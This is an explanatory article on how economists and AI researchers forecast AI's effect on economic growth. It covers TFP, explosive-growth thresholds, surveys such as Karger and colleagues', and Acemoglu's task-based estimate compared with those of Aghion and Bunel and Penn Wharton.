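# Economists and AI researchers on how fast AI will transform the economy

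## Growth rates, productivity and what explosive growth means

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much AI will speed up economic growth. Forecasts published since the release of ChatGPT range from an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year over the coming decade to an extra 30, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Most of the low forecasts come from academic economists and from forecasters at central banks, investment banks and international bodies, while most of the high ones come from people at AI companies and closely tied research groups. Tom Cunningham, in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), calls this second group "AI insiders" and compares their forecasts with those of economists. The highest forecasts describe explosive growth, which usually means growth about ten times as fast as today's.

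### GDP, labour productivity and TFP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise after inflation. GDP can grow because more people work, they work longer, or they produce more per hour. Labour productivity measures only output per hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing inflation-adjusted output by hours worked.

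An hour of work may yield more simply because the worker has more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves that out, since it compares output with labour and capital combined. Economists calculate it as a remainder. In the textbook formula that Charles Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, sets out,

Y = TFP × K^α × H^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is physical capital, H is labour adjusted for skill, and α is a number between zero and one, usually about a third. Anyone who knows Y, K and H can solve for TFP. The result takes in new ideas and better management, along with whatever the other numbers miss, and one economist called it "the measure of our ignorance".

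A gain in TFP eventually raises output by a larger percentage. Suppose AI raises TFP by 1%. Output first rises by 1%, and some of the extra output becomes new machines, which raise output again, until capital has grown in step with output. With α at a third, the final gain is 1/(1−α), or about 1.5%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use a multiplier of that size in their AI forecast. The same ratio appears in an estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Cunningham records that estimate as 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

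US TFP currently grows at about 1% a year and GDP at about 2.4%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, uses these rates as its baselines. At these rates, an extra half a percentage point would raise TFP growth by half but GDP growth by only about a fifth.

### A richer economy or a faster-growing one

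A technology can make an economy richer without making it grow faster for long. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek distinguished these effects in a 2023 projection that Cunningham summarises. If generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work accounts for 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%. If that gain is spread over ten years, it adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth. The boost to growth then ends, but the economy stays 18% larger than it would have been.

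A lasting rise in the growth rate needs another source, which in their projection is faster innovation. This adds one percentage point to annual growth indefinitely, and its effect builds up slowly. If productivity grows at their baseline of 1.5% a year, output after 20 years is about a third higher than at the start. With the 18% step, it is roughly 60% higher. With both the step and the extra point, output nearly doubles.

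A ten-year average growth rate may not show whether a forecaster expects AI's boost to growth to fade or to increase. Alex Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035, nearly 3% larger by 2055 and 3.7% larger by 2075. In this forecast, the boost to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then shrinks. People who forecast explosive growth expect the growth rate itself to climb.

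### The arithmetic of compounding

An economy growing at a steady rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The table applies this to four rates.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 15 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 3.4 times |
| 15% | 5 | 4 times | 8 times | 33 times |
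| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times | 51 times | about 700 times |

Even one percentage point of annual growth matters over a generation. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists' median forecast is 2.5% growth, which would make the US economy worth $43.7 trillion in 2050. Their forecast for very rapid AI progress is 3.5% growth, which would make it worth $54.7 trillion, a quarter more. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, notes that this is roughly the gap between the US economy of 2016 and today's.

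People have poor intuition for growth rates. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas, two economists who expect large but gradual gains, advise first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the annual rate. To become twice as rich, a country must grow by 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7%, a year. To become ten times as rich, it must grow by about 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make it a hundred times as rich as at the start.

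These rates apply only if growth jumps to its new pace at once. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 would require about 6% a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise would require nearly 25%. Each year of ordinary growth raises the rate needed afterwards to reach a given level of wealth by a fixed date.

The bottom row of the table is the hardest to picture. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, the economist Benjamin Jones compared it with all of economic history. He noted that income per person in the US is now about 100 times the level at which people starve, and that 25 years of growth at 30% would multiply today's income by several times that factor. Tom Davidson, whose report Jones was reviewing, replied that some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, against a world average of about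 $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold gain, which would take about 18 years at 30%, and Davidson thought it would need little new physical infrastructure. His view of infrastructure seems optimistic, since spending at that level includes houses, land and other people's time. But his example does show that consumption could rise a hundredfold without goods that nobody has yet imagined.

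### The historical record

Income per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably even pace, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars). The Great Depression cut it by nearly a fifth in four years, but by 1939 it had passed its previous peak. The table combines long-run figures from Charles Jones with recent ones from Karger and colleagues. Jones uses "the West" to mean Western Europe and the United States.

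| Place and period | Measure | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| The West, years 1 to 1000 | GDP per person | −0.03% |
| The West, 1500 to 1820 | GDP per person | 0.15% |
| The West, 1820 to 1900 | GDP per person | 1.24% |
| United States, 1870 to 2007 | GDP per person | 2.03% |
| United States, 1950 to 1973 | GDP per person | 2.50% |
| United States, 1951 to 1973 | Total GDP | 4.06% |
| United States, 2021 to 2025 | Total GDP | 2.4% |

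The postwar boom appears twice because much of its GDP growth came from population growth. Total GDP grew by about 4% a year, but the average American's income grew by 2.5%, only half a percentage point above the long-run rate. The US population now grows more slowly, so if GDP grew by 4% today, income per person would be growing faster than it did during the boom.

Poorer countries have grown much faster while catching up. China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea all had spells of double-digit growth. In Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu, an AI researcher, took these cases as a reason not to dismiss very high rates. Clancy, an economist, granted that they leave some chance it could happen again, but noted that economists do not usually attribute them to a sudden influx of intelligence. The precedent is only partial, because these countries could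 adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, whereas a country at the technological frontier has to invent new ones. Catch-up growth does show that factories, roads and power stations can be built fast enough to support growth of about 10% a year.

Data from before the industrial era are poor, but growth must have been close to zero because, as Benjamin Jones points out, people cannot live below a certain level of consumption. If income per person had grown 2% a year to reach $3,000 in 1870, the average American of 1670 would have lived on less than $60 a year.

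### Which stretch of history to extrapolate

Economists who expect modest effects usually start from the last 150 years, which have the best data. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer all spread through the economy after 1870, and several of them automated parts of research. Charles Jones observes, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that none of them changed the long-run US growth rate. The blog's author adds that it may have taken all these inventions just to keep growth at 2%. Someone who accepts that reading will expect AI to help maintain that rate, not raise it.

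Despite the steady record of past growth, Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, though slowly at first.

Researchers who take explosive growth seriously look much further back. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder then named Open Philanthropy, tracks world output over about 10,000 years. Annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the next took about five hundred, so a simple extrapolation puts 30% growth only decades away. One curve that fits the data well has output reaching infinity by 2047. Infinite output is impossible, so the curve must fail at some point, but the fit alone doesn't show where.

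Davidson favors the longer record because, he argues, growth reinforced itself for most of history. More output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. On this account, the steady 2% growth comes from a period when growth could no longer produce more researchers by itself, and AI systems able to do research could restart the loop. Electricity and computers would then be weak precedents for AI, because neither could replace people in every kind of work.

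Benjamin Jones accepts that growth accelerated but objects to measuring the acceleration in multiples. For a rise to 3%, the multiple is ten if ancient growth was 0.3%, a hundred if it was 0.03%, and infinite if it was zero. In each case growth rose by about three points, and the historical record contains nothing like a rise of 30 points. Davidson conceded that the multiple is fragile, but answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth, and would have been wrong. His answer counts against calling 30% growth impossible, but it doesn't give a reason to expect such growth or show when it might happen.

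Most of the disputed forecasts concern roughly the next ten years. Davidson gives the 150-year record more weight for the near future and the longer record more weight for distant dates. By that rule, the long history of accelerating growth gives only a little support to a forecast of 30% growth in the 2030s, so such a forecast has to rest on evidence about AI itself.

### Thresholds for explosive growth

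Writers define explosive growth differently. Davidson defines it as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same number but require world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 84 the next year, that 40% growth would not qualify, because output would have to exceed 130.

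In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average growth rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy applied this to income per person in a rich country, which grew at about 2% a year, and got 20%. Ten years at that rate would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress. World output grows at about 3% a year because it also includes population growth and catch-up by poorer countries, so the same multiple gives 30%.

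Moll and Imas cite a bet with a lower threshold as evidence that people will put money behind their view. The bet is that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Whether a forecast counts as explosive growth can depend on the threshold. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. No rich country has sustained such a rate, but it is below the threshold that Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu set.

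### Why the forecasts do not line up

The headline range of 0.1 to 30 points mixes several measures. In Cunningham's list, the economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year refers to US total factor productivity. The investment bank Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points refers to US labour productivity over the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI. The 30% from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI, is the growth rate of total world output in 2035, including the 3% or so that would have happened anyway.

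Converting the units makes the forecasts a little easier to compare. With the multiplier of 1.5, Acemoglu's figure becomes about a tenth of a point of labour productivity growth, and GATE's becomes about 27 points of extra growth. Such corrections can change the order of the low forecasts, which are only a few tenths of a point apart, but they barely change the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts.

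At the high end the multiplier stops working, because it assumes that human labour stays scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a model in which output grows by more than 30% a year with no TFP growth. Investment in that model pays for more AI workers as well as more machines, so the workforce can expand as fast as the capital stock. An economist could therefore forecast TFP correctly and still fail to predict the explosive growth in output.

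## What surveys and published forecasts show

The widest disagreement about how fast AI will transform the economy is among people who chose to publish forecasts. When researchers ask larger groups of economists and AI experts the same questions, the typical answers are much closer together.

### Published forecasts

Cunningham collected forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth from 2025 to 2035. Most of the economists expect 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, while most of the AI insiders expect 3 to 30. The table gives the main figures from published models and estimates. The rows use different measures and cover different regions, so small gaps between them mean little.

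| Forecast | Year published | Points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | 2024 | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | 0.15 |
| International Monetary Fund (Europe) | 2025 | 0.2 |
| European Central Bank (euro area) | 2025 | 0.29 |
| McKinsey | 2023 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| OECD (US) | 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| OECD (US and other high-exposure countries) | 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel | 2024 | 0.68 to 1.3 |
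| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | 1.5 |
| Bank for International Settlements | 2024 | 2.5 |
| Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek | 2023 | 2.8 |
| Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh | 2024 | 18 |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | 2025 | 30 |

Several of the low forecasts in the table share a method, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Central Bank apply Acemoglu's approach to Europe. Aghion and Bunel get the bottom of their range by putting their own reading of the evidence into his formula. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed a productivity boost of 1.5 points a year rather than estimating one, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, and then modelled its effects on the economy.

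Two of the highest figures come from academic economists, and Korinek contributed to both. The 2.8 points from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek are the sum of the one-off and lasting gains in their projection. Korinek and Suh's 18% comes from a simulation in which AI learns to do all human work within 20 years. Wages in that simulation eventually fall by about 85%. The same paper also models a future in which AI can never do some tasks, so the 18% is what would follow from full automation, not a measure of how likely Korinek and Suh think it is.

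The 30% at the top of the headline range is the GATE model's result under its default settings. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. His "timelines for that kind of growth are longer", and he allows that the model may be wrong.

Some AI insiders expect far less. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that he expects AI to leave growth at its usual rate of about 2% a year, much as computers did. Dario Amodei's more recent figure of 10 to 15% is well above Karpathy's but well below GATE's.

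Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology. He called the prospect outlandish, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). US GDP was about $31 trillion at the end of 2025, so reaching $44 trillion would take growth of 7 to 9% a year before subtracting inflation. Even this scenario has slower growth than Amodei describes.

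Not all economists give low forecasts. The labour economist Gad Levanon expects total US GDP to grow by 3 to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). That is roughly one percentage point above the recent US rate.

### One questionnaire for economists and AI experts

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample contains 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Twenty-seven of the AI experts work in the AI industry, and the other 25 study AI policy at think tanks and similar organizations. The questionnaire took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour, plus prizes for the best written reasoning.

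Respondents forecast average annual growth for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049, periods the study labels 2030 and 2050. They first gave an overall forecast, then forecast growth under each of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, and said how likely each scenario was. These answers let the researchers separate disagreement about AI's capabilities from disagreement about its economic effects.

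- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory.

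The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI matches people on cost and reliability, which is hard for a robot working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario a higher chance, 45.0%, and the rapid one 12.6%. The public gave the rapid scenario 18.1%. Every group, including the AI experts, thought the rapid scenario was the least likely of the three. Economists disagreed a good deal among themselves, with a quarter putting the slow scenario at 17% or less and another quarter putting it at 60% or more.

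The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The three expert groups have the same median growth forecast for 2030. For 2050, the median AI expert's forecast is half a percentage point higher than the median economist's, and the gap grows to 1.8 points if AI progress is rapid. No group's median is close to explosive growth. Respondents also gave a high figure that they thought growth had only a 10% chance of exceeding. For 2050 under the rapid scenario, the median high figure was 7.0% among economists and 9.3% among AI experts. A few experts forecast growth well above 10%, but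 their forecasts have little effect on the median.

These forecasts are for total growth, whereas Cunningham's list gives the growth that AI adds. A rough conversion is to subtract 1.7%, the typical long-run projection by government agencies and private forecasters. The overall forecasts for 2050 then imply that AI adds 0.8 percentage points according to economists and 1.3 according to AI experts, both within the range that economists publish. Under the rapid scenario, the figures rise to 1.8 points for economists and 3.6 for AI experts, and the AI experts' figure only just reaches the bottom of the range for AI insiders. The conversion is rough because those projections may already include some effect from AI, and the respondents' forecasts may differ from them for reasons other than AI.

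The economists, who forecast 2.5% for the years to 2030, are more optimistic than most official forecasters. Of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, eight lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8%, is higher. The economists also expect TFP growth to rise from about 1.0% a year to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. The information technology boom of the late 1990s may have added about 0.65 points, so the economists expect AI to have roughly the same effect on productivity growth as computers and the internet did, but after a slower start.

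Their rapid scenario involves considerable upheaval, even with GDP growth of 3.5% a year. The share of adults who work or look for work falls from about 62% today to 55% in 2050, and the researchers attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. The richest tenth of households come to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023. Each of these numbers has a precedent in American history, but they have never occurred together. Because fewer people would be working, output per hour would have to grow faster than GDP, at 4.0% a year by the economists' estimate.

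### The reasons respondents gave

The economists put the combined chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61%, yet forecast growth barely above the 2.4% of recent years. In their written explanations, they most often said that technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Many pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Consistent with this, they expect workers to use generative AI in about 10% of working hours in 2030, up from 3% in 2024, and in 40% by 2050. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, they expect it to assist with only 24% of working hours that year.

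Others named forces that could cancel out AI's gains, including trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration. Respondents also cited shortages of energy and chips and the time it takes to build data centres. Under the rapid scenario, some economists worried that AI could hold growth back by causing mass exit from the workforce, social unrest or a threat to human survival. One respondent saw a real chance of much faster growth in that scenario but also expected expensive retooling and systems that break down in complicated settings.

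The researchers used a language model to find and count these reasons, and checked the results by hand. The tally shows which arguments economists thought worth writing down, but not how much each one affected their forecasts.

The economists' forecasts are consistent with one another. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 are 2.0% under slow AI progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probability they gave each scenario yields 2.47%, almost exactly their overall forecast of 2.5%. The overall forecast accounts for the rapid scenario but is still low because the economists expected growth to stay below 4% even in that scenario.

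### Why the gap is smaller among respondents

The results partly reflect who took part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met the criteria for the final sample. They invited every living winner of the economics Nobel, along with other prominent economists, but only two from this group were in the final sample. The questionnaire took a working day, which may have deterred them. The economists who answered were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and continent made little difference, but the researchers could not adjust for what the people who declined think about AI.

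The survey has even less data from industry. About 2,200 invitations to AI company staff, including some duplicates, produced 27 usable respondents. The researchers chose research and engineering staff at random within each company. About four in five invitations went to people at companies drawn from a list of heavily funded AI companies, which was separate from the researchers' rankings of leading model developers. A randomly chosen engineer won't necessarily share the views of a chief executive or a researcher who builds growth models. Cunningham's AI insiders felt strongly enough about growth to publish a numerical forecast, and people who expect little change probably have less reason to write about it.

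Earlier evidence also suggests that AI researchers in general are more cautious than their best-known colleagues. For a 2024 paper, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI will outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. A researcher who expects this in 2047 has little reason to forecast 30% growth in 2035.

The survey's display may also have made answers more similar. Respondents saw a chart of past growth beside each question, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have tied forecasts too closely to history. Five-year average US growth has stayed within a narrow range since 1980, so 10% would have looked absurd on such a chart. But the AI experts saw the same history and still forecast 5.3% for 2050 under rapid progress, well above the historical range.

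The rapid scenario may also be milder than what some insiders expect. It covers everything beyond a threshold, from AI that just surpasses people at most tasks in 2030 to AI that surpassed them years earlier and now improves itself. Respondents had to forecast growth for the whole category. People who expect the extreme end would forecast higher growth for that case alone, but the survey didn't ask about it separately. The researchers concede that their sample and scenarios may have missed the boldest beliefs.

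The survey included very few of the prominent people in this debate, so its results do not prove that they are exaggerating. The survey is better evidence about ordinary economists and AI company staff, whose typical growth forecasts differ by less than a percentage point.

### Polls of prominent economists

The well-known economists missing from that sample do answer shorter polls from the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school, which regularly asks a panel of leading US economists whether they agree with a one-sentence statement. One statement was that AI adoption will substantially increase growth in real income per person in the US and Western Europe over the next ten years. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the Center's 2025 polling, most panelists agreed that AI will raise productivity but were uncertain by how much.

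The economists' comments show the range of views behind that summary. Acemoglu wrote that the applications needed for substantial growth "aren't around yet" and will take time to perfect and adopt. Chad Syverson of Chicago expects substantial gains but thinks official statistics may understate them at first. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley wrote that AI might lead to less education and lower productivity. Pete Klenow of Stanford wrote only that "the stock market seems to think so."

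In an earlier poll, *AI and Productivity Growth*, the Kent Clark Center looked further ahead. It asked about growth over the two decades after AI's first ten years of use, and whether AI would have a substantially bigger effect than the internet has had. Acemoglu said he was uncertain about growth.

None of these answers implies a specific growth rate, because the statements don't define "substantial". Income per person normally grows by about 2% a year, so an economist could reasonably call an extra half a percentage point substantial. An AI insider who expects 15% growth would agree with the same statement.

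### Surveys since February 2026

Karger and colleagues closed their survey before the AI advances of mid and late 2026. The May 2026 version of their paper reports the same headline forecasts. The best check on whether opinion was already changing is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to collect monthly forecasts over three years from computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Connacher Murphy and colleagues, describes the panel's aim as mapping what experts and the public believe about AI and why. The topics change from wave to wave, and the fourth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered how AI will affect AI research.

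Panelists in the February 2026 wave gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than respondents to the main survey had, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

Later in the year, the institute found that about 80% of each group it surveyed expected no great change in the world between 2026 and the end of 2030, EconoTimes reported in October. The institute asked about the world in general and did not ask for a growth rate.

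Economists have also answered several newer, less detailed surveys. The *Financial Times* polled 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the US and published the results on October 18. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that 54% of them expect AI to bring significant gains in growth and productivity to many or nearly all of the G20 economies over the next decade. In September the National Association for Business Economics surveyed 151 of its members. Its *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) describes them as optimistic about AI and productivity but increasingly attentive to the risks of financing so much infrastructure.

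Short-term forecasts have hardly moved. In October the IMF predicted US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, assuming that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Macroeconomists in a survey dated November 30 also expected continued growth, and their most common answer put the start of the next recession in 2029 or later. They thought the most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026). These forecasters expect AI to affect the economy over the next few years mostly through investment, which can stop, and much less through productivity.

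None of these newer surveys repeats the detailed growth questions of Karger and colleagues, so it is unknown how far economists have revised their long-run forecasts. Their earlier answers imply that if the advances of 2026 had made every economist certain of the rapid scenario, and nothing else had changed, their median forecast for growth to 2030 would have risen from 2.5% to about 3.3%. To forecast growth much above 3.3%, they would also have to change their minds about how such capable AI affects an economy.

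## The case for small gains from the tasks AI can do now

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) gives the lowest of the prominent forecasts, that AI will raise US TFP by about 0.7% in total over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, calculates this figure by adding up the savings AI can make on individual tasks. Economists at the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD have since used versions of his method.

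The 0.7% is a total, though readers often mistake it for a yearly figure. The economist Tyler Cowen corrected this misreading in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and added that he would find 0.7 points a year plausible. Other economists have since used Acemoglu's formula and reached almost exactly 0.7 points a year.

### From savings on tasks to a gain for the economy

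Acemoglu treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as answering a customer's email or laying a pipe. AI can take a task over from workers or help them do it faster, and either way the task becomes cheaper. He then uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result by the economist Charles Hulten, to turn these savings into a gain for the whole economy:

TFP gain = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

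Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2% of an economy's costs and new software makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can now produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources, so TFP rises by 0.2%. The gain depends only on bookkeeping's share of costs and the percentage saved, so even a brilliant invention adds little to TFP if it affects a tiny share of costs.

The theorem is exact only for small changes. After a large fall in cost, people change what they buy and how they produce it, so the original share is no longer the right weight. If spending on a task shrinks as the task gets cheaper, each further saving adds less to output. This effect is central to the bottleneck models that other economists prefer.

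### Acemoglu's four inputs

Two of Acemoglu's inputs determine how many tasks AI affects. The first is exposure, the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up, which he puts at about 20%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* traces this figure to a 2023 study in which researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania rated how much of each job task a language model could handle. The second input reflects that businesses will use AI only where it is profitable. Researchers at MIT, IBM and the Productivity Institute had estimated that automation would be profitable for 23% of the computer vision tasks that machines could eventually do, and Acemoglu applies that share to all exposed tasks. Multiplying the two inputs gives his estimate that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy within ten years.

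The other two inputs set the saving on each task. Acemoglu assumes that AI cuts labour costs by 27%, the average result of two experiments. In one, ChatGPT made professional writing 40% faster, and in the other an AI assistant raised the output of customer service staff by 14%. But labour accounts for only 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks, and AI does not reduce the cost of buildings and equipment. The overall saving is therefore 27% of 53.5%, or 14.4%.

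The full calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

which is a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu's first draft, from April 2024, used a labour share of 57% and arrived at 0.71%, which is why both numbers are in circulation.

He then lowers the estimate because both experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where a good result is easy to recognise. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and AI has no objective measure of success to learn from. With smaller savings on those tasks, the ten-year gain falls below 0.55%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that Acemoglu puts the corresponding rise in GDP at 1 to 1.5%. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years," Acemoglu told MIT, though he found it disappointing compared with the industry's promises.

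The forecast is low mainly because AI would affect only a small share of tasks. Even if AI did that 4.6% of the economy's work at no cost, and the economy still needed the same mix of tasks, output would rise by only about 5% in ten years, or half a percentage point a year. Within this framework, a much larger forecast requires AI to affect many more tasks.

### The same formula with ten times the gain

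Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula. The table follows MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that lets readers try their own inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
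| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

The inputs differ by at most a factor of three, but the differences multiply. Exposure contributes the most to the gap and has the weakest support. Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from a study that compared AI with the abilities each job requires, while studies that examine jobs task by task find 18.5% to 20%. A job can require abilities that AI has without including any task that AI can complete, so the 60% may include much work that AI will not make cheaper. The 60% is also a share of work, and Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the share of GDP is similar.

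Aghion and Bunel's second change is easier to defend. The 23% reflects the cost of AI at the time of the computer vision study, and Acemoglu in effect holds that cost fixed for a decade. They cite evidence that computing costs fall by 22% a year. At that rate, according to the study's projections, automation would pay off in about half of the tasks after ten years. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would be about 80%. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, raising the 23% to 50% would increase his ten-year total from 0.66% to about 1.4%.

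Acemoglu disagrees with Aghion and Bunel about which experiments to count when estimating cost savings. He leaves out a trial in which programmers worked 56% faster with an AI assistant, because it tested one narrowly defined task. Aghion and Bunel include it. They also note that the gain in customer service grew from 14% in the first month to at least 25% later.

Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by taking the lowest and highest plausible values for every input. Acemoglu's forecast is at the very bottom of that range. They call 0.68 their median, but it is the product of their preferred inputs, not the midpoint of a probability distribution.

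They check the result against history. European labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s, and US growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the computer and internet boom. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth. The comparison adds little independent support, because economists disagree about whether AI is as important as electricity.

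### Penn Wharton and the OECD

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) starts from the same task ratings as Acemoglu but finds twice the exposure, 40% of GDP rather than 20%. The difference comes from how Arnon and Acemoglu read two of the five bands, which sort tasks by how much of the task AI could do. The middle band runs from 50% to 90% but also has a score of 0.5, added to make comparisons easier. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, and he left the band out because he counts only tasks of which AI could do more than half. Arnon includes the band at 70%, which fits the original definition better. He also counts the band from 90% to 99% at 95%, where Acemoglu counts it at 75%. Using 40% in Acemoglu's calculation would double his total to about 1.3%.

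Arnon still estimates a small gain, because he keeps the assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating at first and adds an adoption timetable modelled on earlier digital technologies. AI then adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. He allows for progress, with labour cost savings rising from 25% to 40% over the coming decades and the affected share of GDP growing from just under 10% to about 15%. But once most businesses have adopted AI, the boost fades to less than 0.04 points. It lasts at all only because the industries that use AI most were already growing fastest and come to make up more of the economy. If he also counts tasks of which AI can do less than half, the gain by 2075 is 4.4% rather than 3.7%.

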